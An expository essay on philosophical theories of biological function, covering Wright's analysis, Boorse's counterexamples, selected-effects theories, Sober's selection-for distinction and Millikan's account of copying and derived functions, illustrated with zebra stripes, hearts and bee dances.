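# Natural functions from copying and selection, and whether they can ground goals

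## What a theory of natural function has to explain

The function of a part of a living thing is what that part is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, kidneys are for clearing waste out of it, and myelin, the sheath around many nerve fibres, is for helping signals travel along them efficiently. Biologists and doctors constantly talk this way. When doctors call a kidney diseased, they often mean that it fails at something kidneys are for. But modern biology doesn't explain hearts or kidneys as the work of someone with a purpose in mind, so philosophers have long argued about what such claims mean and whether they can be literally true. Probably the most common answer among philosophers is that a part has its function because of what earlier parts of the same kind did. Philosophers of mind have used this answer to explain how a belief can be about something, and some writers now ask whether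 training similarly gives an artificial system functions, or even goals.

The stock example is the nose. A nose warms air on its way to the lungs and also holds up spectacles, but only the warming is its function. In *Candide* (1759), Voltaire satirises the idea that noses exist to carry spectacles through Dr Pangloss, who believes it and thinks it explains why people wear them. Nearly everyone can see that Pangloss is wrong, but it is surprisingly hard to say why, because the nose does both things and both are useful. A very short-sighted person might even benefit more from the nose holding up spectacles than from it warming the air.

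### Three demands

The philosopher of biology Justin Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), lists three things that philosophers have traditionally wanted a theory of function to do. One is to distinguish functions from lucky accidents, which is the problem in the nose example.

A theory of natural function also has to account for how functions can explain why traits exist. In 2014, Tim Caro and his colleagues argued that a function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies. Garson points out that they meant this to explain why zebras have stripes rather than plain coats. Biologists do not always use "function" in this way, and Garson does not claim that they do. But when they do, an effect of the trait, such as fewer bites, somehow has to explain why the trait exists.

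A theory of natural function also has to allow an item to have a function that it cannot perform. Someone who breaks an arm skiing has an arm that cannot do what arms are for, but it is still for those things, which is why it counts as injured. In the kidney disease glomerulonephritis, the tiny filters in the kidney swell and work badly, yet filtering remains the kidney's function. Philosophers call functions "normative" because items can fail to perform them, and Garson warns that the word has nothing to do with values or ethics here. A camera is broken when it cannot do what its manufacturer made it to do, but a kidney has no manufacturer. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson therefore asks in what sense a kidney is supposed to filter blood, rather than to support hard deposits of calcium along its inner wall.

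Together, the three demands favour theories that define a part's function by its history, and much of the argument for such theories is that they meet all three. Garson says that theorists differ a little over what belongs on the list, and he does not defend it in the 2016 paper. One can also reject the demand about explanation, as the philosopher Robert Cummins in effect does. He takes a part's function to be what it now contributes to some capacity of the system around it, however the part got there.

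### The trouble with time

Saying that a kidney "is there to filter the blood" seems to cite the filtering as the reason for the kidney. But a kidney has to be in the body before it can filter any blood. Taken at face value, the statement makes a later event the cause of an earlier one, although causes come before their effects. Garson calls this the problem of backwards causation. Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, include it among the standing objections to purposive language in biology, along with the suspicion that such language implies a mind where there is none.

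The problem is easy to solve when there really is a mind involved. Somebody who jogs for her health is moved by her present thought of next year's health, not by that future health itself. Cars have windscreen wipers because somebody foresaw what the wipers would do. Thomas Aquinas argued from cases like these to the existence of God. He held that mindless things in nature plainly act for ends, and that some intelligent being must direct them, just as an archer must aim an arrow for it to reach its mark. Kant, on one of the views he expresses, also held that purposes depend on a prior idea in some mind, but he rejected appeals to a supernatural mind in scientific explanation. On this view, talk of purposes in nature serves to prompt research by having us study organisms as if someone had made them for a purpose.

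Most recent theorists want to avoid both conclusions. They want to naturalise function, that is, to give an account that does not appeal, in Allen and Bekoff's definition, "directly or indirectly to the motives of a conscious designer", and on which claims about function can still be true. They need a natural process in which causes come before their effects and what an item does helps to explain why items of that kind exist.

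### Natural selection, and the difference between a type and its instances

Natural selection is such a process. It needs a population whose members vary, and offspring that tend to inherit the traits in which their parents differ. If some variants leave more offspring than others because of those differences, they become more common. Biologists call a variant's success at leaving offspring its fitness. Selection depends on relative fitness, so a zebra's coat only has to do better than the other coats in the population.

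An invented example shows how fast a variant can spread. Ignoring the complications of sex, suppose that one zebra in a hundred has stripes, that foals take after their parents, and that striped zebras leave 5 per cent more offspring than plain ones because flies bite them less. The ratio of striped to plain zebras then grows by a factor of 1.05 every generation. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 99 to 1 after about 190 generations. Biologists say that a variant has reached fixation when every member of the population carries it.

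Chance alone can spread an allele (one of the alternative versions of a gene) to every member of a small population, even if it does its carriers no good. So the fact that every zebra has stripes does not settle whether stripes are for anything. Someone who claims that stripes are for deterring flies is claiming that some zebras left more descendants than others because their stripes deterred flies.

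Every cause in this story comes before its effect. An effect may still seem to explain its own cause unless we distinguish a type from its instances. "The heart" can mean a type, the kind of organ that all hearts belong to, or one instance of that type (philosophers often say "token"), such as the heart now beating in a particular woman's chest. Her heart formed before it pumped anything, so its pumping cannot explain its forming. But her ancestors lived long enough to have children because their hearts pumped, and the children inherited what it takes to grow a heart. The pumping of earlier instances therefore explains the presence of a later one.

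Biologists saw the connection early. Garson quotes the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington, who wrote in 1906 that in the light of Darwin's theory every reflex must have a purpose. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, similarly said in 1963 that cats' claws are for catching mice, in the sense that selection produced claws of that shape because they caught mice. But the vocabulary of purpose embarrassed many biologists. Some would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. In 1958 the evolutionary biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomy" to solve this problem. The older word, "teleology", had come to suggest either final causes, which act from the future, or a divine plan. The new word let biologists describe a system as end-directed without implying either.

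Pittendrigh did not say what being end-directed consists in. Ernst Mayr, another evolutionary biologist, tried to in the following decades. He called a process teleonomic if a program, meaning coded information, controls it and leads it towards a given end. His main example was DNA retained by selection, but he also meant to include nervous systems shaped by experience. Garson comments that "leading it towards an end" is itself a teleological notion, so the definition does not fully explain what it was meant to explain.

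### Wright's two clauses

The philosopher Larry Wright published a much shorter answer in 1973. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits it with turning the whole debate in a new direction. To say that the function of X is Z, on Wright's analysis, is to say two things:

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a result of X's being there.

Godfrey-Smith explains why nobody had defended anything so brief before. Carl Hempel and others had understood an explanation as an inference from premises, including a law, to what is being explained. On that view, citing the heart's function should let one infer that there are hearts. It doesn't, because the fact that people need their blood to circulate doesn't imply that they have hearts in particular. Wright required only that an explanation rule out some alternatives to what happened, or make them less likely. Which alternatives matter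 depends on the context. By that standard, "because it pumps blood" can be a good answer to "why is it there?"

People had noses long before anyone had spectacles, so noses are not there because they hold spectacles up. Holding up spectacles therefore fails clause (a), and Pangloss is wrong. Warming the air passes, provided that it helped our ancestors to leave descendants. Clause (b) excludes ordinary causal explanations that have nothing to do with function. A stone lies at the bottom of a pond because it sinks in water, which satisfies (a), but it fails (b) because its sinking is not a result of its lying at the bottom.

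Wright's "because" is the ordinary causal one, and it does not require an effect to come before its cause, since in the biological cases X names a type. Garson describes a cycle in which things of a certain type have an effect, and that effect causes things of the same type to exist later, either the same ones that have persisted or new ones they have produced. Wright called this a consequence-etiology, "etiology" being the medical word for a causal history. For windscreen wipers, the cycle passes through the thoughts of a manufacturer who knows what wipers do, while for noses it passes through survival and reproduction. Wright intended his two clauses to cover both cases, and they mention neither process.

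Godfrey-Smith emphasizes Wright's attention to accidents. Many earlier analyses held that a part has a function when it contributes to some goal of the system it belongs to. Wright objects that a part can contribute to a goal by luck. He counts the contribution as a function only if it explains why the part is there. This requirement makes the mention of goals unnecessary, so Wright drops it.

### Boorse's leaking hose

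The philosopher Christopher Boorse replied in *Wright on functions* (1976). In one of his counterexamples, as Garson retells it, a laboratory hose springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas. Any scientist who comes close enough to seal the leak breathes the gas and falls unconscious, so the hose goes on leaking.

Let X be the leak and Z the knocking out of scientists. The leak is still there because it knocks out scientists, which satisfies clause (a). Scientists fall unconscious because the leak is there, which satisfies clause (b). By Wright's analysis, the function of the leak is therefore to knock out scientists. But it seems wrong to say that the leak has a function at all.

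A defender of Wright gains little by objecting that the gas explains only why the leak persists, not how it began, because the fly-deterring effect of stripes does not explain how the first striped zebra came about either. Allen and Bekoff describe what they call the standard line on functions, which holds that functional claims are meant to explain "the existence or maintenance of a trait" in a population. A defender of Wright who excluded explanations of maintenance would have to reject a great many real functions along with the leak's.

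Boorse also pointed out that obesity can make a person sedentary and a sedentary life can keep them obese, but nobody would say that the function of obesity is to keep people sedentary. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's examples, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one, and the current would otherwise wash the small rock away. Holding up the larger rock explains why the small one is there, so under the formula, that is the small rock's function.

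The leak differs from a heart in two ways. A heart comes from a line of earlier hearts, whereas the leak is not a copy of an earlier leak that knocked out scientists. Some earlier hearts also pumped better than others, and the animals that had them left more descendants. The leak, as Garson says, did not get its place by being more effective than something else at knocking people out. Godfrey-Smith, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, builds both points into the analysis. On this account, only members of lineages linked by reproduction have functions of this kind, and a member's function is whatever past members did that explains, through selection, why the present ones exist.

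Garson raises another case that helps separate these two requirements. Suppose a doctor listens to a patient's chest, hears that something is wrong, and saves the patient's life. The heart is still there partly because of the noise it makes, so the noise satisfies both of Wright's clauses. Unlike the leak, this heart also descends from earlier hearts. But the noise is not a function, because selection never favoured hearts for making it.

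The repair also helps explain how something can fail to perform its function. If the leak stopped giving off gas, somebody would mend it, and it would be odd to call it a defective leak in the meantime. A heart that has never pumped can be called defective because it belongs to a type whose earlier instances did pump, and spread because they did.

Requiring a lineage makes the theory less general, and generality had been much of the attraction of Wright's version. A new kind of gadget has a function as soon as its designer builds the first one, before there is any lineage of such gadgets. Fred Dretske, a philosopher of mind, describes inner states that, through learning, come to control an animal's movements because of what they indicate about the world. Godfrey-Smith notes that these states fit Wright's two clauses easily but are very hard to see as members of a lineage whose earlier members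 did the same.

William Harvey's case raises a different kind of difficulty. He worked out in 1628 that the function of the heart is to drive the blood in a circle. This was more than two centuries before Darwin, so Harvey cannot have meant anything about selection. Garson reports two replies. Karen Neander's is that the theory analyses what modern biologists mean by "function" and need not fit what Harvey meant. Millikan offers it as a theoretical definition, like the definition of water as H2O. People could identify water, and be right about much of what it does, long before chemists knew what it was made of. On her view, Harvey could likewise have identified the heart's function without knowing that it depends on selection.

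## Selected effects: having a function because of past selection

Most of the later debate is about a theory that adds lineages and selection to Wright's analysis. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of the trait did that led selection to favour it. Philosophers call this its selected-effects function, or sometimes its etiological function. The best-known versions come from Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, Paul Griffiths in 1993 and Godfrey-Smith in 1994. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, print all four together and think they agree much more than they differ. But the four versions are not equivalent, and in some real cases the answer depends on which one we use.

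### Four definitions compared

In the table, F is the effect that is supposed to be the function.

| | The item | Its ancestors | The selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Is a copy of earlier items, or the product of something that already has F as its function | Did F, partly because of the properties that the item copies | Has no explicit mention; the item exists because its ancestors did F |
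| Neander | Is part of an organism and develops from its genotype | Did F and so added to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors | Favoured the genotype because of F |
| Griffiths | Is a trait that some members of a population have | Gained fitness for their bearers by doing F | Explains, through recent episodes, how common the trait is now, and the explanation must cite F |
| Godfrey-Smith | Belongs to a family linked by copying and is a component of a larger biological system | Did F through a copied property and so made the larger system fitter | Favoured them recently because they did F |

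(Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own offspring and also the help it gives to its relatives' reproduction.) All four require that F did some good in the past, and that this good is part of the reason such items exist now. None requires the present item to do F, or even to be able to.

Millikan's definition has the widest scope. She means it to cover words, customs and tools as well as organs, whereas Neander's, which mentions genotypes, covers only organisms. To cover so much, Millikan offers two ways for a thing to have a function. A can opener built on an entirely new principle does not qualify in the first way, because it is not copied from any earlier can opener. But on her view the builder's intention has its own function, getting cans opened, which it normally performs by leading to the production of something that opens them. The new can opener therefore has what she calls a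 derived function.

Millikan's wording, unlike the others, also never mentions rivals to the trait. Buller (1998) explains in *Etiological Theories of Function* that selection favours a trait only if some members of the population had a different version, did worse because of it, and faced the same environment. If one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift an identical chair that is bolted to the floor, Buller says, the difference is not in their strength. Suppose a certain step in making sperm has been the same in every animal of a species because no mutation ever produced an alternative. Earlier instances of the step helped animals to reproduce and so helped to produce the present ones, which seems to be enough for Millikan's first condition. But selection has never favoured the step over anything, so it has no function under the other three definitions. Buller suspects that such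 cases are common, since studies of wild populations have found selection on many traits of bodily form but on very few physiological traits and almost no biochemical ones. Millikan probably did not intend to disagree with the others, since she wrote in 1993 that an effect counts as a function only if selection favoured the item over other traits because of it.

Godfrey-Smith requires the trait to help a larger system because of cases like the segregation distorter gene in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. A male fly with two different versions of a gene normally passes each on in about half of his sperm. The segregation distorter disables the sperm that carry the other version, so it is present in 95 to 99 per cent of the sperm that work. Males with two copies of it are sterile or die before they can breed. Earlier copies of the gene disabled sperm in this way, which explains why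 there are copies now. Taken literally, Millikan's first condition therefore makes disabling sperm the gene's function. Godfrey-Smith points out that biologists do not call this a function, and that they keep the word for traits that are generally helpful. His definition excludes the gene because the gene does not succeed by making flies fitter, and the definitions of Neander and Griffiths exclude it for much the same reason.

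Griffiths's definition concerns only why the proportion of a population that has the trait is not zero. Garson defends it with the example of the ruff, a wading bird whose males come in three forms. One form mimics females and makes up only about 1 per cent of males, and selection may keep it that rare. The mimics' unusual features still have functions, so a definition limited to traits that all or most members share would be too narrow.

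### Selection for and selection of

All these definitions assume that we can tell which of a trait's effects caused it to be selected. This is not trivial, because traits have many effects. Animals whose hearts pumped well had offspring whose hearts also pumped well, but the hearts of both parents and offspring also made a thumping sound, so the thumping spread as far as the pumping did.

Elliott Sober drew the distinction almost everyone now uses between selection *of* and selection *for*, and illustrated it with a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). The toy is a closed tube divided by shelves, with holes that get smaller from each shelf to the one below. It contains balls of different sizes, each size a different colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom. Sober says that there was selection *of* green balls, because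 those are the balls that reached the bottom, but selection *for* being small, because the balls got through the holes due to their size and not their colour.

In biology, there is selection *for* a property when having it helps organisms survive and reproduce, and selection *of* whatever other properties the successful organisms happen to have. This distinction correctly identifies the heart's function. Our ancestors' hearts kept them alive by pumping blood, which carried oxygen to their tissues. The thumping sound contributed nothing, so a silent heart that pumped equally well would have served them just as well. There was therefore selection for pumping but only selection of thumping, which is why pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is not.

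Buller shows that we cannot work out which effect of a trait was selected for just from how many offspring each animal had. Polar bears' warm coats are also heavy, so bears with warm coats and bears with heavy coats have the same average fitness, because they are the same bears. To find out that selection favoured the coat for its warmth, we have to know how coats helped bears to survive, and this means working out what the coat contributed to the workings of the living animal. This is the kind of analysis that, according to Cummins, gives a part its function. Buller concludes that even a theory on which functions depend on selection needs causal-role functions, since a trait's selected effect has to be something that it once contributed to its bearers' survival or reproduction.

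Biologists already had a similar concept, adaptation. Many of them call a trait an adaptation for a task only if selection made it common because it helped with that task. Amundson and Lauder (1994) observe in *Function Without Purpose* that a trait is an adaptation in this sense exactly when it has a selected-effects function. They say biologists could use this notion of adaptation if the selected-effects notion of function were unavailable.

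### The stripes worked through

The zebras of the previous section make the distinction easy to see in numbers. Because their stripes deter flies, the odds of being striped (the number of striped zebras divided by the number of plain ones) grow by a factor of 1.05 each generation. The odds start at 1/99, so after n generations they are

odds = (1/99) × 1.05ⁿ

Half the population is striped when the odds reach 1, which happens when 1.05ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. The change is slow at first. The striped share rises by about a twentieth of a percentage point in the first generation and is still only about 10 per cent after 50 generations. When about half the population is striped, the share rises by more than one percentage point per generation.

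If flies landed on striped coats as readily as on plain ones, striped zebras would have no advantage. Each generation would multiply the odds by 1, so, leaving chance aside, the odds would stay at 1 to 99. Stripes also make it easy for researchers to tell one zebra from another. If we remove that effect but keep the deterrence, the factor is still 1.05 and half the population is still striped after about 94 generations. In this population there was selection for deterring flies, but only selection of coats that are easy to recognise.

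A trait can also have more than one function. Suppose that stripes give zebras a 3 per cent advantage by deterring flies and another 2 per cent by keeping the zebras cooler. Together, these effects multiply the odds by about 1.05, as before. Without the deterrence, the factor is 1.02, and the striped zebras need about 232 generations to reach half the population instead of 94. Each effect made its own difference, and Neander allows for multiple functions by writing "a/the" proper function in her definition.

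### Effects that always occur together

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argue in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that natural selection cannot support the distinction between selection for and selection of. They think this undermines Darwinian explanations of traits in general, not only theories of function. If they are right, selected-effects theories have a serious problem.

The argument begins with effects that always occur together. Suppose that every heart that pumped also thumped, and vice versa. Then the animals with pumping hearts were the same animals as those with thumping hearts, and they left the same descendants. Yet selection is supposed to have favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping, and something has to make this true.

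A dog breeder can select for speed rather than for the long legs that come with it, because she has speed in mind. Natural selection has no mind, but it might still select for the heart's pumping rather than its thumping if there were a law of nature that animals with pumping hearts do better, and no such law about thumping. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini deny that there are such laws, because whether a trait is useful depends on the rest of the animal and on where the animal lives. They conclude that there is no fact about which of the two effects selection favoured.

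Sober replies that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and that two properties can always occur together even though only one causes the outcome. I think his toy is a good answer to the argument. It has no mind, and there is no general law that small balls end up below large ones. In this tube every small ball is green and every green ball is small, but the green balls reached the bottom because they were small. We can check this by painting a small ball red or adding a large green one. With hearts and stripes, we can similarly ask what would have happened if one effect had been missing and the other had not.

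Fodor objects to this kind of answer that events which never happened cannot have affected which animals had offspring. That is true, but the answer does not require them to have done so. In each ancestor, blood carried oxygen to the tissues, and the sound did nothing comparable. We ask what would have happened to an animal with a silent heart in order to tell which of the two made the difference.

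Still, the test of asking what would have happened does not always give the right answer. Suppose that flies carry a deadly disease and that stripes protect zebras from it in two ways. Flies seldom land on a striped coat, and the few that do are too confused to bite. If either effect alone would fully protect zebras, removing just one changes nothing. The test would then imply that selection favoured stripes for neither effect, even though removing both would eliminate the advantage. We have to look instead at what protected the actual zebras, which was mostly that flies did not land on them.

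The test also has trouble with effects that are steps in a single process. Stripes keep flies from landing, which prevents bites, which prevents disease, which leads to more foals. Removing any one of these steps removes the advantage, so the test does not single out one as *the* function. This is usually not a serious problem for biologists, who can mention whichever step interests them. It is more serious for philosophers who want functions to settle exactly what a mental state is about, as with the frog whose visual system responds both to flies and to small dark moving things.

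I think Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are wrong that there is never a fact about what selection favoured a trait for, though there may not always be a single precise answer. Amundson and Lauder are quite pessimistic about whether anybody can discover such facts. They say that people who study the form of organisms regard it as virtually impossible to identify afterwards how selection acted on a particular structure. If so, a great many traits may have selected-effects functions that nobody will ever be able to establish.

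### What Harvey knew

William Harvey knew what the heart was for long before Darwin. *Teleological Notions in Biology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes him writing in 1616 that the heart's chief function is "the transmission and pumping of the blood". Millikan lists several philosophers, including Boorse and Wright himself, who used Harvey's case to argue against defining functions by natural selection. Some of them added that if "function" meant selected effect, evolutionary theory would be true by definition, whereas biologists had to discover that it was true.

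Neander replies that her theory analyses only what modern biologists mean by "function". She compares them with chemists, who all use "water" for a liquid made of H2O molecules, whatever other people mean by it.

Schwartz (2004), in *An Alternative to Conceptual Analysis in the Function Debate*, finds the comparison unconvincing. Chemists explicitly learn a definition of water, but biologists have no agreed definition of function, which is a large part of why philosophers started arguing about function. He also points out that if the question is what biologists have in mind, it seems to be one for psychologists.

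Some biologists clearly do not have selection in mind when they talk about functions. Amundson and Lauder describe a tradition in anatomy that goes back to a 1965 paper by Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert, in which the functions of a part are all the physical and chemical properties that arise from its form, including those the animal never uses. An anatomist in this tradition might measure how a muscle behaves at 40 per cent of its resting length, even if the muscle never shortens by more than 10 per cent during the animal's life.

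Garson, following a later article by Neander, replies that biologists use "function" in two senses. In the minimal sense, a function is just an activity that a structure makes possible; for example, the kneecap makes it possible to extend the knee. In the proper sense, a part can malfunction, and functions differ from side effects. Selected-effects theories are about the proper sense, so the anatomists' usage does not refute them. This reply seems fair, but it does not show that biologists who use the word in the proper sense are thinking about selection.

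Millikan's theoretical definition avoids the problem because it does not analyse anyone's concept. She also thinks conceptual analysis is a hopeless project. Amundson and Lauder, who defend a rival notion of function, accept that a theoretical definition answers the objection. They say that gold had its atomic number even though Harvey did not know that either.

A theoretical definition can still be wrong. Jade turned out to be two chemically different minerals that look alike, and "function" might similarly cover several different things. Millikan claims that it does not, and that actual organs, purposive behaviours, tools and words all have proper functions that match what people ordinarily call their functions. This is a claim about the world, and cases where something's proper function differs from what people ordinarily call its function would count against it.

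Harvey's knowledge also looks less surprising if, as Capraru suggests in *Teleological functional explanations*, saying the stomach is for digestion implies only that some causal history explains why there are stomachs in terms of what they contribute to digestion. Aristotle and the theologian William Paley would have agreed with modern biologists that there was such a history, but disagreed about what it was. Harvey could have known that hearts are there because they pump blood without knowing how this came about.

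Schwartz would treat a definition of function as a proposal about how to use the word from now on. His main example is the rear flippers of sea turtles. Selection adapted the legs of the turtles' ancestors for swimming, but females also use their rear flippers to dig holes for their eggs. Turtles may never have differed in any inherited ability to dig, in which case there was never selection for digging. Schwartz searched a database of the biological literature going back to 1982 to see whether biologists would call a flipper dysfunctional if it could swim but not dig, and found no cases that settled the question. Millikan classed digging as a proper function in 1993 but dropped the proposal behind that classification in 1999. Schwartz takes this to show that the current notion of function is vague, and that philosophers who settle on an answer are choosing it rather than discovering it.

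If he is right, Harvey's use of the word without selection in mind is no objection to using it more precisely now. But then a selected-effects theorist can no longer claim to have discovered what functions were all along. How we define "function" doesn't affect whether selection ever favoured turtles' flippers for digging.

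## Copying: when one thing counts as a reproduction of another

The function of a turtle's flippers depends on what earlier flippers did, but not on what penguins did with theirs. A selected-effects theory therefore has to say which earlier items matter, and resemblance is not enough. Millikan's answer is that the later items must descend from the earlier ones by copying. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, treats this as the central idea of Millikan's whole approach to functions, because a copy always comes from something earlier.

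### What makes something a copy

Millikan set out her definition in 1984, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a course handout on the book, breaks it down into three conditions. For B to be a reproduction of A,

(a) B must share certain features with A,

(b) some law must explain why they share them, so that the match is not a coincidence, and

(c) B's having the features must depend causally on A's having them.

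The dependence in (c) requires that if A had been different in the relevant respect, B would have been different in the same way.

A photocopy meets all three conditions, but only for some of its features. If the original had said "Tuesday" instead of "Monday", the copy would say "Tuesday" as well, so the machine has reproduced the wording. Both sheets are also white, but the machine did not reproduce the color. The tray held white paper, so the copy would have been white even if the original had been yellow.

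Genes fit the definition very well. DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds. Whichever base is at a given position in the old molecule will, barring errors, be at the same position in the new ones, so a mutation in the old molecule also appears in its copies.

Two coins can look alike without either being a copy of the other. Suppose that two mints, each unaware of the other, strike small silver coins with a horse on them. The resemblance is a coincidence, so the coins fail (b). Two coins struck from the same die at one mint meet (b), but they fail (c), because filing the tail off one horse would not change the other. According to the handout, Millikan treats mass-produced goods in general this way, as replicas of a prototype and not of one another.

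A child who learns the word "dog" from her mother copies its consonants and vowels, but not the pitch of her mother's voice. The consonants and vowels count as copied because she would have said "hund" if her mother had. Millikan supposes that speakers normally keep reproducing a word only because it does some stable job, which also requires hearers to keep responding to it in a stable way. None of this involves genes. Millikan (2014, *The Language*) says she used to call proper functions "biological functions" in informal settings, which misled readers into thinking they all come from selection among genes. Millikan (2021, *Biofunctions*) also says that a mispronounced word that nobody understands may still have the function of the words it was copied from.

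### Why a heart is not a copy of a heart

Millikan calls a group of items a first-order reproductively established family if they share a feature because they were copied from one another or from the same model. Copies of a gene form such a family, as do utterances of "dog". Coins from one mint also form a family because they are copied from a common model, though not from one another.

Hearts do not fit this pattern. Repairing a faulty valve in a woman's heart does not change the hearts of children she has afterwards, so condition (c) fails. Changing the genes in the egg could change the child's heart. Mother and child have similar hearts because copies of the same genes helped to build both.

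Millikan therefore adds higher-order families. Similar items form a higher-order family if members of some established family produced them, had the function of producing such items, and did so in the Normal way. "Normal", which she capitalises to distinguish it from "usual", refers to how such items were produced in the historical cases that explain why the producers still exist. Fertilising an egg is the Normal outcome for a sperm, even in species where only one in many millions does so.

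This means the definition applies first to genes and then to the hearts they build. Earlier copies of certain genes helped to build hearts, and the genes spread partly for that reason, so building hearts is one of their functions. The hearts form a family of their own. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helps to explain why genes that build hearts, and therefore hearts, still exist. The account is not circular, because the genes can get their function from what early hearts did, whether or not those hearts already had functions.

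A heart with a hole between its chambers did not develop in quite the Normal way, but Millikan still counts it as a heart. She requires only that its development come close to the Normal way, and she leaves open how close. So there may be no fact about whether a small lump of muscle in a badly malformed embryo is a heart that cannot pump or not a heart at all. Millikan thinks this is right, because sharp definitions are of little use where there are no sharp boundaries in nature.

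### A new colour and a new dance

In Millikan's example, a new kind of can opener gets a derived function from its builder's intention, even though the first item of a kind seems to have no ancestors that could give it a function. She thinks new items also get derived functions throughout nature, and her explanation starts with mechanisms whose function is to produce a relation.

An adding machine may show 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on the next, but it does the same thing both times, which is to produce the sum of the numbers that somebody entered. Millikan gives a chameleon's pigment-moving mechanism a similar description. Its function is to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on. (This assumes that chameleons change colour to hide. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, points out that they may also do it to signal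 to one another.)

Suppose a chameleon sits on a shade of brown that none of its ancestors encountered. Its colour-changing mechanism now has the function of turning the skin that shade, which Millikan calls an adapted function. The resulting colour has the derived function of keeping predators from seeing the chameleon. Although no earlier skin of that shade hid anything, the colour gets this function from the mechanism, which has always hidden chameleons by changing their colour.

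As Roloff states the definition, a product inherits only the functions that the mechanism performs *by* making it. If the pigment cells also had the function of shielding the body from sunlight, whatever colour they took, the new colour would not inherit that function.

Honeybees are the more famous example. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly off in a direction that depends on the angle of her dance. In the common honeybee, if she runs 47 degrees to the right of vertical, they fly 47 degrees to the right of the sun. Suppose no bee in her line had ever danced at exactly that angle. Then selection cannot have favoured the 47-degree dance itself. But it did favour a mechanism that makes dances match the position of nectar and so sends other bees there. Since the nectar is at 47 degrees, the new dance has the derived function of sending them in that direction.

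The dance also has a function in a more ordinary way. All the dances of a species belong to a higher-order family, and earlier ones helped bees by sending others in the direction that matched the angle of the dance. This function usually matches the job of the mechanism that produces the dance. But if the nectar is at 47 degrees and the bee mistakenly dances at 57, the dance's function as a member of its family is to send bees to 57 degrees, while the mechanism's job was to send them to 47. A theory that explains the dance's meaning by its function has to choose between these.

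Learning can produce new functions in the same way. Young sea otters learn what to eat from their mothers, through a mechanism whose function, according to Millikan, is to get a pup to eat whatever its mother eats. If the mother eats sea urchins, the pup acquires a disposition with the derived function of getting it to eat sea urchins. If she eats abalones, it acquires a disposition with the derived function of getting it to eat abalones.

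Garson objects that this is ad hoc, because Millikan first denies functions to things that are not copies and then introduces a second kind of function to give them back. He would prefer a core theory that covered such cases directly, including connections between nerve cells that the brain retains but does not copy. Roloff replies that there is no second kind of function, because turning this chameleon brown is just what the mechanism's function of matching the background amounts to when the background is brown.

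This is a good reply if the mechanism's function is as general as Millikan says. Her rule is to describe a function in the most general terms that still explain how it works. She takes her main example from Sober. Fruit flies that live in high temperatures for many generations evolve thicker skins, which would also protect them from the cold. Sober and Millikan both say that the skins are for insulation, even though only heat killed the flies' competitors. Someone who insisted that the skins are only for keeping heat out could equally insist that bee dances are only for indicating the directions that earlier dances indicated, and then the 47-degree dance would have no function.

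Millikan argues in defence that the skins work the same way in both cases, by slowing the exchange of heat. How an item works can also count against a general description. As she notes, an adding machine might look up each answer in an enormous chart of sums. It would then have no general principle for adding, and so no general function. Similarly, whether a new dance has a function depends on whether bees have a rule for turning directions into angles or a separate dance for each direction.

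### Copying without competitors

Millikan denies that copying and a useful effect are enough for a function. She says that if a function required only that the effects of earlier items helped to keep the series going, each stage of any cyclical process would have one. In the water cycle, for example, rain fills the sea, water evaporates from the sea, and the vapour later falls as rain. Clouds are poor examples of copies, since an oddly shaped cloud has no oddly shaped descendants, but Millikan does not rely on that. She requires that the lineage survived because a feature was correlated with a useful effect. This correlation needs negative cases as well as positive ones, so there must have been competitors that lacked the feature and did worse.

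Buller thinks this requires too much. He distinguishes two theories that other philosophers had treated as one. On the weak theory, a trait has the function of doing F if it is hereditary and its earlier instances, by doing F, contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so helped to produce more instances of the trait. The strong theory adds that selection must at some point have favoured the trait over an alternative because it did F. Every function on the strong theory is therefore also a function on the weak theory, but not the other way round.

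The sperm-making step from the previous section, which never had a rival, has a function only on the weak theory. Buller adds the case of a complex organ in which only some parts vary. Suppose some animals in a population have stronger heart muscle than others, and selection favours them, while the heart valves have never varied. Selection has then favoured strong hearts and strong heart muscle, but never the valves. On the strong theory the valves have no function, although no heart could pump properly without them. Buller says functions should "trickle in" from the whole organ to the inherited parts it needs.

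A flying fish has to get back into the water to survive, and its weight brings it back. The biologist George Williams thought it absurd to call this a biological function of weight, since physics guarantees that the fish will come down. Buller agrees, and says that the weak theory is not so permissive as to count it as one. Weight as such is not hereditary in his sense, because no gene could make a fish weightless. A particular weight, such as 7.6 pounds, could be hereditary, and it might have a function if it affected how long the fish could glide.

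In *The Role of Selection in Functional Explanations*, Sant'Anna (2014) objects that Buller cannot separate functions from mere effects without appealing to selection. Sant'Anna asks how we could tell that a trait contributed to an animal's success if no animal had ever been without it. Buller's answer is to study how the trait contributes to survival, fertility or mating, much as a physiologist would.

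An argument of Millikan's makes this harder than it sounds. She asks whether human shoulders have the function of keeping clothes on, and so of keeping people warm. To find out whether shoulders make people fitter, it seems that we should compare people with shoulders to people without them, but then we have to say what people would have instead. With natural selection there is an answer, because the competitors actually existed and had something definite in place of the trait. Without competitors, we have to make up the alternative.

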